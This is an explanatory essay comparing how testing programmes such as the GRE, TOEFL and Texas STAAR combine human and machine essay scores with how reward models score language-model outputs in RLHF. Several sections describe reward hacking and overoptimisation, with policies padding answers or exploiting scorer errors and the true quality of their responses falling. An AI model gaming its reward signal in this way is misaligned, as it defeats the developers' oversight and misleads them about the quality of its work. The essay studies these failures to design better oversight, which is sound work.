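# Hybrid human-machine essay scoring as a template for overseeing reward signals

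## What do essay scoring and reward modelling have in common?

Automated essay scoring uses software, called a scoring engine, to predict the score that a trained human reader would give an essay. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American organisation behind the GRE and TOEFL exams, has run an engine called e-rater since 1999. In artificial intelligence, a reward model similarly predicts which responses people would prefer. Developers use its predictions as scores to train a language model, which they call the policy. This training method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

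Automated essay scoring and reward modelling both substitute cheap predictions for human judgements, which are expensive to collect for large numbers of texts. *Contrasting Automated and Human Scoring of Essays* (Zhang, 2013) reports that more than 655,000 people took the GRE in 2012 and wrote over 1.3 million essays. For a single academic experiment on reward models, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) scored 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, a total of 12.5 million texts, which is too many for people to read.

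Both substitutes can also fail in the same way, by giving a higher score to a text that is no better. Testing programmes have had over two decades to build defences against this problem, which AI developers call reward hacking. How much developers can borrow from those programmes depends on how similar the two kinds of scorer are, and on how similar a student is to a policy.

### Two padded texts

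In *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) asked students and teachers to write essays that would trick e-rater into giving them undeserved scores. One essay, which repeated several paragraphs 37 times, received the highest possible score from e-rater and the lowest from human readers. According to Zhang, ETS has since fixed this particular flaw.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) reports a comparable test of reward models. Researchers had a language model rewrite correct solutions to grade-school maths problems to be two or three times as long, adding explanation without changing the mathematics or the answer. A reward model built on DeBERTa, an older language model, picked the correct solution over an incorrect one 49.5% of the time when the correct solution was concise, which is about chance, and 83.7% of the time when it was verbose.

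Policies trained on such scores start to pad their answers. In a footnote to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) report seeing optimised policies give very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

Length causes trouble because it correlates with quality in the data. *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) notes that a scorer using only essay length agrees with human readers almost as well as they agree with each other. It adds that such a scorer is clearly not valid, which is a reason to be wary of agreement rates. In reward modelling, *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) traces the length bias to annotators, who may unconsciously mistake a longer answer for a more comprehensive one. In both cases the scorer learns a real correlation, which breaks once somebody adds length on purpose.

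Padding does not raise scores with every scorer, though. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM based Automated Essay Scoring* (Ravindran and Choi, 2025) found that appending a copy of each essay to itself changed a modern neural engine's scores by 0.93 points on average on a 1–6 scale. *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026) tested the same duplication on a scorer that uses GPT-5 models, and the average score fell from 3.11 to 2.82 on a 1–5 scale. The two results are not strictly comparable, because the second study used short answers of around 54 words about workplace and classroom dilemmas.

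Reward models vary just as much. *PIKA* (2025) reports that the answers its reward model chose were only 7.5% longer than the ones it rejected, and that the longest of five candidates won 30.8% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Several newer models in *One Bias After Another* favour concise answers instead. One picked correct solutions 81.2% of the time when they were concise and 56.2% when they were verbose. A policy trained on that bias would presumably drift towards terseness. Because different scorers overrate different things, the defences have to work without anyone knowing in advance what a particular scorer overrates.

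### How developers build the two scorers

Attali and Burstein describe how essay-scoring engines are traditionally built. Developers collect a few hundred essays on a topic, each scored by as many human readers as possible. Software then measures features of every essay, and a statistical procedure finds the feature weights that best predict the human scores. In e-rater V.2, the features include rates of error in grammar, usage, mechanics and style, and measures of organisation, development and vocabulary. The list on ETS's *e-rater® Scoring Engine* page today is much the same.

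None of these is what a reader cares about. Attali and Burstein borrow two terms from earlier work, "trins" for the intrinsic qualities of writing and "proxes" for measurable approximations of them. The organisation feature, for example, is a prox. It compares the essay with a template of an introduction, three main points with a supporting idea each, and a conclusion, and lowers the score for missing parts. The development feature is the average length of those parts. A student who knows this can include every part without having much to say.

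More recent engines rely less on hand-designed features. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2024), in *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, rank the options from most to least transparent, from handcrafted features through the internal representations of a language model to prompting a language model with the scoring guide. Developers fit all of these to human ratings except the prompted model, which has no explicit tie to human scores unless they fine-tune it. But an engine that learns from human scores also inherits their biases, as Zhang warns.

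A reward model also learns from people, but from comparisons. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. The standard way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. If the reward model gives response A the score r(A) and response B the score r(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

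P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point gap gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a two-point gap gives it an 88% chance. Training adjusts the model to make the annotators' actual choices as likely as possible. Because the probabilities depend only on the gaps between scores, adding ten points to every score would not change them. An essay engine's score of 4 refers to a level in a scoring guide, whereas a reward of 4 has meaning only in comparison with another response's reward.

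The human labels are noisy too. Coste and colleagues put typical agreement between annotators at 60–75%. The finished model also outputs a single number with no estimate of its uncertainty. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a central weakness of the standard design.

Then comes a step with no equivalent in testing. Developers train the policy to raise its reward, minus a charge for straying from the model it started as. They measure the straying with KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is zero when the policy still answers exactly as it did at the start. For a single response y to a prompt x, the training score is

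r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives this response, π₀(y|x) is the same probability for the starting model, and β sets the price. If training has made a response 100 times likelier, the logarithm is about 4.6, and with β = 0.1 the charge is 0.46 points. This is the KL penalty.

The penalty limits how far the policy moves, but it doesn't correct errors in the reward. Hahami and colleagues restate the optimal policy for this objective, which gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). If β = 0.1 and two responses start out equally likely, the one whose reward is one point higher becomes about 22,000 times as likely as the other, whether the reward model gave the extra point for quality or by mistake.

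### The defences that look alike

High-stakes testing programmes, such as those for admissions or licensing, typically do not rely on a single score. A second reader, either a person or an engine, scores the same essay independently. (In some tests the machine's score is used only to check the human score and does not count towards the result.) The counterpart in training is an ensemble, in which several reward models score the same response and a fixed rule combines their scores. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on identical data and varied only the random seed. Models trained this similarly may not be independent enough to serve as second readers, which would weaken the comparison with essay scoring.

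When two readers' scores for an essay differ by more than a set amount, the programme brings in another reader to resolve the difference, a step called adjudication. A training run can do something similar through routing. When the reward model's score for a response seems uncertain, the system sends that response to a slower and stronger judge, usually a large language model.

Some essays should never get an ordinary machine score. E-rater flags responses that look off-topic or inconsistent so that staff can set them aside for review. A similar problem arises in reward modelling with out-of-distribution responses, which are unlike the reward model's training data. A detector for these responses would serve roughly the same purpose as e-rater's flags.

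Essay scoring and reward modelling both have human audits, and these carry over from one to the other with little change. Casabianca and colleagues describe programmes that have two people score a sample of responses, or that mix essays with known expert scores into a reader's normal workload. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends evaluating policies with fresh human judgements, because a high reward alone is not enough evidence.

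### Where a policy stops resembling an examinee

So far the analogy holds up well, because it compares scorers. It gets much weaker when it comes to whoever is being scored.

A test taker writes one essay and gets back a single score, from which it is very hard to work out which sentence helped. A policy gets many more tries. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) describes a setup in which the policy wrote two stories for each of 192 prompts at every step for about 460 steps, or some 177,000 stories in total. Every verdict fed into an update except those on tied pairs, which the trainer discards. The people who set out to stump e-rater had to guess at its weaknesses, but a policy doesn't need to know how the scorer works, because training reinforces whatever happened to score well.

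The two scores also differ in how easily they can be corrected. Scoring an essay doesn't change it, so if the score turns out to be wrong, the programme can have the essay read again and issue a new score. A reward has already changed the policy by the time anyone doubts it. Correcting the reward afterwards does not undo the change, so the developers have to return to a saved copy and repeat the training from there. A two-day wait for an adjudicator is a minor nuisance to a testing programme, but a training run must either pause for the answer or continue and receive it too late.

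This difference is partly to the examinee's disadvantage. A student can lose a university place over one wrong score, even if the engine is right on average. A policy is not owed fairness on each score, and random errors in its rewards tend to average out over thousands of updates, so the danger comes from errors in a consistent direction.

Student essays also change more slowly than a policy's responses. Next year's examinees will write much like this year's, though they do adapt with help. Perelman's *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* describes a program that fills incoherent essays with the features scoring engines reward. But someone had to build that program, and ETS researchers had time to respond with a flag for its output. In reward modelling, the rewards themselves keep changing the distribution of the policy's responses, moving it towards whatever the scorer overrates. Attali and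 Burstein record an old objection that automated scoring may only work on essays written in good faith. Optimisation against a reward model routinely produces text that exploits the scorer's errors, even when nobody intends to cheat.

### The overoptimisation curve

Gao and colleagues measured how this affects quality. Human labels on the necessary scale would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of the humans. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels, optimised against a proxy, and tracked the gold score. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Overoptimisation is training past the point where a higher measured reward still means better responses.

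The simplest method they studied is best-of-n selection: generate n responses and keep the one with the highest proxy score. The KL divergence this produces is log n − (n − 1)/n, so it grows slowly with n. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, true quality followed

R(d) = d(a − bd)

where a governs the early gain and b the later loss. Taking a = 1 and b = 0.1 gives these values:

| Distance d | KL divergence (d²) | True quality R(d) |
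|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 100 | 0 |
| 12 | 144 | −2.4 |

Quality peaks at d = 5, returns to its starting level at d = 10, and then falls below that of the unoptimised system. These constants are only there to keep the arithmetic easy. Reaching d = 5 by best-of-n would take roughly 200 billion samples per prompt, whereas the largest run by Gao and colleagues used 60,000, for a d of about 3.2. That run was a proper test of the formula because they had chosen it using only data up to n = 1,000.

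For reinforcement learning the curve has a different form, R(d) = d(a − b log d), with its own constants. Quality declines more gradually after the peak, falling back to its starting level at about 2.7 times the peak distance, compared with twice the peak distance for best-of-n. The KL penalty did not improve the trade-off in these experiments. It made the policy stop sooner along the same curve, much as ending the run early would have done, though Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their settings.

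Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mainly to responses that differ from those the reward model was trained on. Suppose, in their example, that longer answers were always better in the training data. The reward model then scores longer answers higher without limit, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers well past the point where that helps anyone. Random error in the reward model cannot explain why quality falls instead of levelling off. If the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise of equal variance (both normally distributed), then half of every gain in proxy score is real, and quality keeps rising.

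These results all date from 2022 and come from models that are now small and old. The pattern has held in newer systems, with some complications. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train no separate reward model, and that less capable models rely more on simple features such as length.

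Raychev and colleagues trained policies to write stories using LLM judges, language models that compare two responses and give a verdict in text. A larger 32-billion-parameter model served as the gold standard, and quality was measured in Elo, a rating computed from wins and losses. On average, policies ended 60 points below their own peak when the judge answered directly and 130 points below when it reasoned in writing first. One run with a reasoning judge peaked at 803 and finished at 501. Even at the best-rated stage of training, 94% of the stories in one setting shared the same opening line. A teacher marking all the stories would notice this immediately, but a judge that compares one pair at a time can't detect how common the line is.

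More human data improves results only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the best-of-n experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best attainable quality grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Taken at face value, this means that 500 times as much data gives about 40% more improvement. Their theory also predicts that the KL divergence a developer can safely allow grows only with the logarithm of the data, and that exceeding that limit risks a plateau or decline in quality.

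The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the decline as inevitable for a broad class of methods that select among samples. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) disputes that an imperfect scorer must produce this pattern, and gives a strong counterexample. A reward model that overrates every response by the same amount still ranks all responses correctly, so selecting on its scores does no harm. Whether errors cause harm depends on whether they favour some behaviour that the policy can produce more of. The gold scores in the newer experiments also come from models, so the experiments show a policy moving away from what a better scorer prefers. This is good evidence about human readers, but it does not measure their judgments directly.

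Evaluations of essay scoring engines rest largely on agreement with human readers over a fixed set of essays. Using the same measure to choose a scorer for training a model can favor the worse option. Raychev and colleagues compared successive versions of one judge, and a version that matched the gold labels 79.2% of the time trained a better policy than a later version that matched them 82.3% of the time.

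## How do tests combine a human reader with a machine score?

A testing programme with a scoring engine can use the machine's scores to catch mistakes by human readers, average them with human scores, or report them on their own. This choice determines whether the score of record, the one universities see, comes from human readers, the machine or both. It also determines when the programme has to pay for another reading.

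The GRE is the best-documented case. Test takers used to write two essays, an "issue" essay defending a position on a general topic and an "argument" essay assessing somebody else's reasoning. ETS dropped the argument essay when it shortened the test in September 2023.

### Two human readers

The oldest design uses two trained readers and no machine. Each reader scores the essay independently on a six-point scale, and the programme averages the two scores. If they differ by more than one point, a third reader resolves the disagreement. Wendler and Bridgeman (2014) describe in *The Research Foundation for the GRE revised General Test* how ETS moved away from this design in 2008, when it began using e-rater on the GRE.

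Third readings were rare. In an early ETS study, the two readers' scores were within a point of each other on 99% of essays. Almost all the extra expense came from the second reading, which ETS paid for on every essay, whether or not the first reader had made a mistake.

The second reading did improve the scores, though. The roughly 1,700 prospective graduate students in the same study also submitted samples of their coursework, which trained readers graded. GRE essay scores from one reader correlated with those grades at 0.31, and scores from two readers correlated at 0.38.

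### Check scoring

ETS hoped that e-rater could replace one of the two readers, and its researchers tested the idea on more than 750,000 essays from 2006 and 2007. On average, e-rater's scores were almost identical to human ones. Its scores on issue essays matched a human reader's more closely than a second human's did.

The averages hid some large differences between groups. Wendler and Bridgeman report that e-rater scored issue essays from China as much as 0.60 standard deviations higher than human readers did, and argument essays by African American test takers as much as 0.18 lower. ETS treated any group difference above 0.10 as a warning sign. If ETS had averaged the human and machine scores, these differences would have affected test takers' scores.

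ETS adopted check scoring, which uses the machine score only to decide whether an essay needs another human reading. One human reader and e-rater both score the essay. If their scores are no more than 0.5 points apart, the human score is final. If they are further apart, a second human reads the essay and ETS averages the two human scores. If the two human scores differ by more than one point, a third human reads the essay (Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues, 2014, *Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine for the GRE*).

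ETS researchers sometimes describe the trigger as any mismatch between the human score and the engine's score rounded to a whole number. This is nearly the same rule, because human readers give whole numbers. If the human score is 4, an engine score of 4.4 rounds to 4 and matches, but 4.6 rounds to 5 and sets off the trigger.

A threshold of 0.5 is strict, given that two humans are allowed to differ by a full point. ETS chose it because no demographic group showed a worrying difference in scores at that setting. ETS estimated that 41% of issue essays and 47% of argument essays would still need more than one human reading. Leaving third readings aside, that comes to 1.41 and 1.47 human readings per essay, compared with two under the old design. Replacing one of the two readers with a machine would therefore save about 28% of human readings rather than half. At the GRE's 2012 volume, the saving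 would be more than 700,000 readings a year.

By ETS's measures, the scores did not get worse. Their correlation with GRE verbal scores stayed at 0.62, and their correlation with undergraduate grades rose from 0.20 to 0.22.

### What a biased engine does to check scoring

Breyer, Attali and colleagues (2014), in *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine*, compared eight versions of e-rater for each type of essay, including versions tailored to a single topic. They found that a generic version was a good alternative to the tailored ones, and confirmed this on people who took the test in spring 2012. They then deliberately made the engine worse by introducing a bias that simulated training on a weaker group of test takers.

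The biased engine increased the need for adjudication by between 5% and 8%, but it also made the final writing scores agree more closely with all-human scoring. An essay gets a second human reading whenever the engine's score disagrees with the first reader's, so a bad engine makes check scoring more like the old two-reader system. ETS would see the engine's errors as higher scoring costs before anyone noticed them in the scores.

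Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, found that check scoring had also prevented the real group differences from harming examinees' scores, both on single essays and on the whole test. Ramineni and Williamson still wanted to know where the differences came from, and whether e-rater, the human readers or both were at fault.

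In an earlier presentation of this research, summarised by Wendler and Bridgeman, 4,005 issue essays from mainland China averaged 2.96 from human readers and 3.41 from e-rater. For white test takers, the averages were 4.00 and 3.97. The essays from China were longer than average and contained more language errors, but they scored well on e-rater's measures of organisation and vocabulary. Five expert readers then rescored some of the essays with the largest discrepancies between human and e-rater scores. These were 90 issue essays from China and 313 argument essays by African American test takers and test takers from China and Taiwan. The researchers concluded that e-rater gave too little weight to language errors, too much to length and occasionally too little to content.

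Human and machine scores differ partly because the two kinds of scorer work differently. Ramineni and Williamson found that human readers seemed to follow conditional rules, whereas e-rater adds up weighted features. A human might decide, for example, that an essay with serious grammatical errors cannot get more than a 3, however long it is, but in a weighted sum, extra length can make up for the errors. ETS researchers also suspected that some test takers in China had memorised blocks of generic text. Human scores have quirks too, because the structure of the scoring scale strongly influenced how readers used it.

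Check scoring still lets some of the engine's error into the final score, because the engine affects which human mistakes get corrected. For example, an essay might deserve a 3 but get a 4 from the engine, while human readers give it a 3 half the time and a 2 or a 4 a quarter of the time each. If the first reader gives it a 4, the engine agrees and the mistake stands. If the first reader gives it a 2, a second reader also scores it, which raises the result to 2.5 on average. Over many such essays the average result is 3.125, whereas two human readers would average exactly 3. Check scoring has reduced the engine's error from a full point to an eighth of a point, which is a good result.

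### Contributory scoring

When the human and the engine agree, check scoring discards the engine's score, which wastes some information. In the coursework study, e-rater's scores alone had a correlation of only 0.24 with coursework grades, compared with 0.31 for one human reader. Combining the two raised the correlation to 0.33. The engine was an early version, so a modern one might add more.

Breyer, Rupp and Bridgeman (2017) proposed in *Implementing a Contributory Scoring Approach for the GRE Analytical Writing Section* that ETS replace check scoring with contributory scoring, which combines human and machine scores into the reported score. To support the proposal, they compared six ways of computing scores on six samples of essays, some from live tests and some from special validity studies.

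A contributory design still needs a threshold for how far apart the human and machine scores can be, because scores as different as 2 and 5 shouldn't be averaged. When the gap exceeds the threshold, a second human reads the essay and the machine's score no longer counts.

A looser threshold sends far fewer essays to a second human reader. PowerScore, a test-preparation company, reports that e-rater comes within one point of the human reader on about 95% of argument essays and 97% of issue essays. A threshold of 1.0 would therefore send about 5% of argument essays and 3% of issue essays to a second human, compared with 47% and 41% at a threshold of 0.5. This saving comes from the looser threshold, not from averaging. ETS could have loosened the threshold under check scoring too, but then many more scores would have rested on one human reader alone. Averaging in the machine's score partly makes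 up for the missing second readings.

Suppose a human gives an essay a 4 and the engine gives it 4.8. The designs treat this essay quite differently:

| Design | Who sets the score of record | What triggers another reading | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two human readers | Both humans | Humans differ by more than 1 | 4.0 if the second human also gives a 4 |
| Check scoring | One human, or two after a discrepancy | Human and engine differ by more than 0.5 | Second human called; 4.0 if that reader also gives a 4 |
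| Contributory scoring, equal weights | Human and engine together | Human and engine differ by more than 1.0 (an illustrative threshold) | 4.4, with no further reading |
| Machine alone | The engine | A flag or a spot-check | 4.8 |

### How far can an inflated machine score move the result?

With equal weights, there is a simple limit. Call the human score H, the machine score M and the threshold t. The reported score is

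(H + M) / 2 = H + (M − H) / 2

If an essay does not go to adjudication, M and H differ by at most t, so the machine's score can move the result at most t/2 from H. With a threshold of 1.0, that is half a point. If the machine's score has a weight of w instead of one half, the limit is w × t. A programme can therefore tighten the limit by lowering w, or by lowering t and paying for more second readings.

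Inflating the machine's score beyond the threshold gains nothing. In the example, an engine score of 5.0 produces a final score of 4.5. An engine score of 5.1 triggers a second human reading, and the final score drops to 4.0 if that reader agrees with the first. A student would struggle to aim for an engine score just inside the threshold, but a policy trained on the final score could drift there.

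The limit caps how far the result can be from the human score, but someone can gain more than that by gaming the engine. Say the human gives a 4 and the engine would have given the original essay a 3.0, for a result of 3.5. If padding raises the engine's score to 5.0 and leaves the human score unchanged, the result is 4.5. Padding has raised the result by a full point, or t, even though neither result is more than half a point from the human score.

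Averaging also lets more of a consistent bias through than check scoring does. In the earlier example of an essay that deserves a 3 and gets a 4 from the engine, the average score was 3.125 under check scoring and would be 3.375 under equal-weight contributory scoring with a threshold of 1.0. For the essays from mainland China, which e-rater scored 0.45 points higher on average than human readers did, equal weights would have raised the group's average by up to about 0.22 points if no essay had gone to adjudication.

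The essays that people wrote to trick e-rater, in the experiment by Powers and colleagues, give a rough idea of what each threshold would catch. According to Wendler and Bridgeman, 26 of these essays got too high a score. E-rater scored eight of them at least two points above the average human score, twelve between 1 and 1.5 points above it, and six half a point above it. A threshold of 0.5 would have caught the first twenty. A threshold of 1.0 would have caught the worst eight and probably some of the middle twelve, while the last six would have gained a quarter of a point each. These were attacks on a very old version of e-rater, but they suggest that thresholds work well against large score inflation and much less well against modest inflation.

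### The GRE and TOEFL in 2026

The GRE probably uses contributory scoring today. ETS's *Interpreting Your GRE Scores* (2026) says that graders evaluate essays on a six-point scale, "including receiving a score from the e-rater® scoring engine", but gives neither a weight nor a threshold. Test-preparation companies give more detail. According to Inspira Advantage (2026), ETS averages the human and e-rater scores if they closely agree, and otherwise averages two human scores. PrepScholar's *How Is the GRE Essay Scored?* also describes an average of human and machine ratings. These accounts are second-hand, but they match what ETS's own researchers proposed in 2017.

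ETS's current figures also show that high agreement between scorers doesn't guarantee a reliable score. According to ETS's *Reliability and Standard Error of Measurement*, the two ratings of a GRE essay agree about 97% of the time. But the reliability of the writing score is only 0.77, on a scale where 1 means no measurement error, compared with 0.94 for the quantitative score. Reliability, as ETS calculates it here, measures whether people keep the same relative standing when they take the test again, which agreement between two ratings of one essay doesn't measure. The standard error of the writing score is 0.40 points, so the half-point shift that a threshold of 1.0 allows is larger than the typical error.

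The GRE also has human readings that do not depend on disagreement. ETS's *Understanding Your GRE General Test Scores* says that content experts review all essays, as do analysts using software that detects similar texts. It links this review to the rules on cancelling scores, so the review seems meant more to catch misconduct than to correct grades. Test takers can also pay for a score review within 90 days of the test, and ETS will report the new score even if it is lower. This works well for people who think their score is too low, but someone who got an undeserved 5 has no reason to request a review.

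A person and an engine used to score every writing and speaking response on the TOEFL, ETS's test of English for non-native speakers. In *Teacher Frequently Asked Questions for TOEFL iBT Enhancements* (2026), ETS states that its AI scoring engine will score these responses, while human ratings train the engine and "provide oversight". TOEFL Resources, a website about the test, quotes another ETS document in which human raters review only a sample of machine-scored responses.

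Sabancı University's *2026 TOEFL iBT* instead tells students that human raters and an AI engine both evaluate the responses. ETS's own description is better evidence, and the two accounts are compatible if humans rate only some of the responses. The TOEFL now appears to be very close to machine scoring alone. (Texas also relies on machine scores for its state tests, but routes selected essays to human readers.)

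Of all the designs, this one looks most like RLHF, because check scoring and contributory scoring both need a human score for every essay.

A programme that has no human score to compare against depends heavily on the tests the engine passed before it went live. *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) lists the usual requirements. The engine's agreement with human readers should be at least 0.70, on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It should also be less than 0.10 below the agreement between two humans. The average machine score should be within 0.15 standard deviations of the average human score.

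An engine can meet such requirements and still predict badly. The paper examines a stricter measure,

PRMSE = 1 − (average of (M − T)²) / (variance of T)

where M is the machine's score and T is the average score that a response would get from a very large number of human readers. A PRMSE of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means that the engine does no better than giving everyone the same average score. The researchers found one test question on which the engine had an agreement of 0.86 and almost no difference in average score, but a PRMSE of only 0.25. Estimating PRMSE takes a sample of responses with at least two human scores each, so even a programme that reports only machine scores has to keep paying for some double human readings if it wants to use this check.

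### When both scorers are wrong

Every threshold in these designs depends on a difference between two scores. If a human and an engine both give a 5 to an essay that deserves a 3, the difference is zero and nobody reads the essay again. The t/2 limit does not help, because the human score it starts from is already two points too high. Two human readers can also make the same mistake, and a machine working alone produces no second score to compare with its own.

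ETS estimates that under check scoring, 59% of issue essays and 53% of argument essays would get only one human reading. Most of those scores are presumably accurate, but we can't tell from the agreement rate how many are not.

The number of shared mistakes depends on how similar the scorers are. Suppose a reader and an engine each overrate one essay in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will overrate the same essay about once in a hundred. If both are misled by the same features, it could happen as often as once in ten, and their agreement would look excellent. Their mistakes are unlikely to be unrelated, since an engine inherits biases from the readers whose scores it learned from.

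To find these errors, a programme has to reread some of the essays on which its scorers agreed, because even the strictest disagreement threshold won't select those essays.

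## How does a state test choose which machine scores people reread?

In Texas, most written answers on state tests get only a machine score, so the state can't choose which answers people should read by looking for disagreement between two scores. Instead, it picks some at random, some because they look abnormal, and some because the machine score seems unreliable.

Texas students take the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR) from third grade through high school. A 2023 redesign cut the number of multiple-choice questions, and The Texas Tribune reported in April 2024 that the new tests had six to seven times as many questions with written answers. *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District* (2025), a Fifteenth Court of Appeals ruling in a dispute over school ratings, gives the 2024 total as about 15.8 million written answers. State law gave the Texas Education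 Agency 21 days to grade and report them.

The agency began using a scoring engine in December 2023. It expected to save $15–20 million a year and told the Tribune that it would need fewer than 2,000 temporary scorers in 2024, compared with about 6,000 in 2023. In 2026, an agency representative told The Austin Chronicle that the agency had almost 10,000 fewer scorers, down from about 15,000, and a net saving of about $9.8 million. These headcounts are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. The lower saving is probably more reliable, since the agency calculated it after the change and the earlier figure was a forecast.

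### The path of a response

The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* describes the whole process for the reading and writing tests. Students wrote 9,690,388 responses to 16 short-answer questions and eight essay questions. Each short-answer question was worth one or two points. The state adds two readers' scores together for each essay, so an essay could earn up to six points for ideas and four for conventions such as grammar and spelling.

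Every response goes to the engine first. Some get an automatic zero that nobody reviews: blank responses, refusals such as "I don't know", responses mostly in Spanish, and text copied over and over. Essays also get a zero if they have fewer than nine words or at least 80% of their text matches the passage, question or directions. About 10% of essays and less than 2% of short answers got a zero under these rules.

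The state then sends about a tenth of responses to human readers at random. It also sends them responses with certain flags, which Texas calls condition codes, and responses for which the engine's score has a low confidence value. This is how many responses people read for each reason:

| Reason for human reading | Short answers | Essays |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 9.8% | 9.0% |
| Flag | 1.6% | 3.7% |
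| Low confidence | 16.3% | 16.5% |
| Total | 27.8% | 29.2% |

Overall, people scored 28.2% of the responses, or about 2.7 million, and the engine alone scored the other 71.8%. (The agency's introduction misprints the second figure as 72.2%.)

If a person reads a response, the human score becomes the score of record. Unlike in the GRE's check scoring, a large gap between the human and engine scores does not trigger another reading.

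The readers do not see the engine's score. If they did, their own scores might drift towards it, and agreement would no longer be good evidence that the engine was right. Two people score every essay that goes to ordinary human readers, and an expert takes over if their scores for ideas or conventions differ by more than a point. Only about a quarter of the short answers that people read get a second reader, with an expert settling any disagreement, so the rest depend on one person's judgement.

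### How the engine estimates its own reliability

The engine, built by the testing company Cambium Assessment, combines two models for each question. For essays, one model learns to predict the first human reader's score and the other the second reader's. Each model gives a probability for every possible score, and the engine uses these probabilities to calculate the most likely total.

Suppose the models give these probabilities for an essay's conventions score, which runs from 0 to 2 for each reader:

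| Score | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The readers' scores can add up to 2 in three ways: 0 and 2, 1 and 1, or 2 and 0. The probability of a total of 2 is therefore

0.2 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.36

By the same calculation, a total of 3 has a probability of 0.35. The engine reports a 2 because that is the most likely total, but it could easily have been a 3.

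A separate confidence model is meant to identify such cases. Its developers record whether the engine's score matched the final human score on responses outside the engine's training data. They then use probit regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, to estimate the chance of a match from the pattern of the two models' outputs. The state sends a response to a person if its confidence value is below the 10th percentile. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), these responses are often on the border between two scores.

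A percentile threshold makes the amount of human reading predictable, but it does not guarantee any level of accuracy. If the engine became worse at scoring every kind of response, a newly calibrated 10th percentile threshold would still send only a tenth of responses to human readers.

The bigger weakness is that the confidence model relies on the two scoring models' outputs. If both models are nearly certain that a bad essay deserves a high score, their outputs can look the same as they would for an excellent essay, and the confidence model has no reason to send it to a person. Students may rarely write such essays, but the weakness matters more when developers route uncertain rewards to a stronger judge, because training pushes the policy towards responses that the reward model confidently overrates.

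### Retraining on the current test

The developers first trained the engine's models for spring 2024 on responses from field tests in 2022 and 2023, in which students tried out new questions. But students might write differently on the real test, and human readers might apply the scoring guide a little differently, so the developers retrained the models on responses from the real test.

Students took the test between April 7 and April 19. As human scores came back for the random sample, the developers collected 181,572 short answers and 50,209 essays. They used 70% of these to train new models, 15% to combine the models and 15% to test them. A few days after testing ended, the new models scored every response again. Their scores became final unless someone had already scored the response or the new models sent it to a person for scoring.

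This two-stage process also explains why about 16% of responses were flagged for low confidence when the threshold was meant to select 10%. The old and new models each flagged about 10%, and the two groups only partly overlapped. The agency has considered using only the new models for routing.

The random sample is useful because it includes responses that are easy for the engine to score as well as hard ones. If the developers had retrained the engine only on flagged and low-confidence responses, it would have learned from an unusual set of students. The new training data was still biased because, as the agency discloses in a footnote, it came mainly from responses on which the two human readers agreed.

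Leaving out disputed responses gives the engine cleaner examples, but fewer of the answers that people find difficult. The developers also built the confidence model from the 15% they held back for testing, so it too learned mostly from clear cases, which could make it worse at recognising doubtful ones. The tenth-grade essay had the least retraining data, with 2,515 essays, of which only 376 were held back.

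The agency told the Chronicle that if an engine does not match human scoring well enough, it pauses scoring, has the engine reprogrammed and rescores all the affected responses. Texas can do this because it has not yet reported the scores. Developers who retrain a reward model partway through a training run don't get the same protection unless they also restore an earlier copy of the policy.

### What the human readings found

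On short answers, the engine agreed with the final human score slightly more often than two human readers agreed with each other. This changed when the confidence value was low:

| Short answers | Engine and human, exact agreement | Two humans, exact agreement | Engine and human, QWK | Two humans, QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 87.1% | 84.8% | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Low confidence | 72.5% | 78.9% | 0.61 | 0.69 |

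QWK stands for quadratic weighted kappa, which treats large disagreements as much worse than small ones. It can be written as

QWK = 1 − (average squared difference between paired scores) / (average squared difference if the scores were paired at random)

Perfect agreement gives a QWK of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Because the formula squares the differences, a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement.

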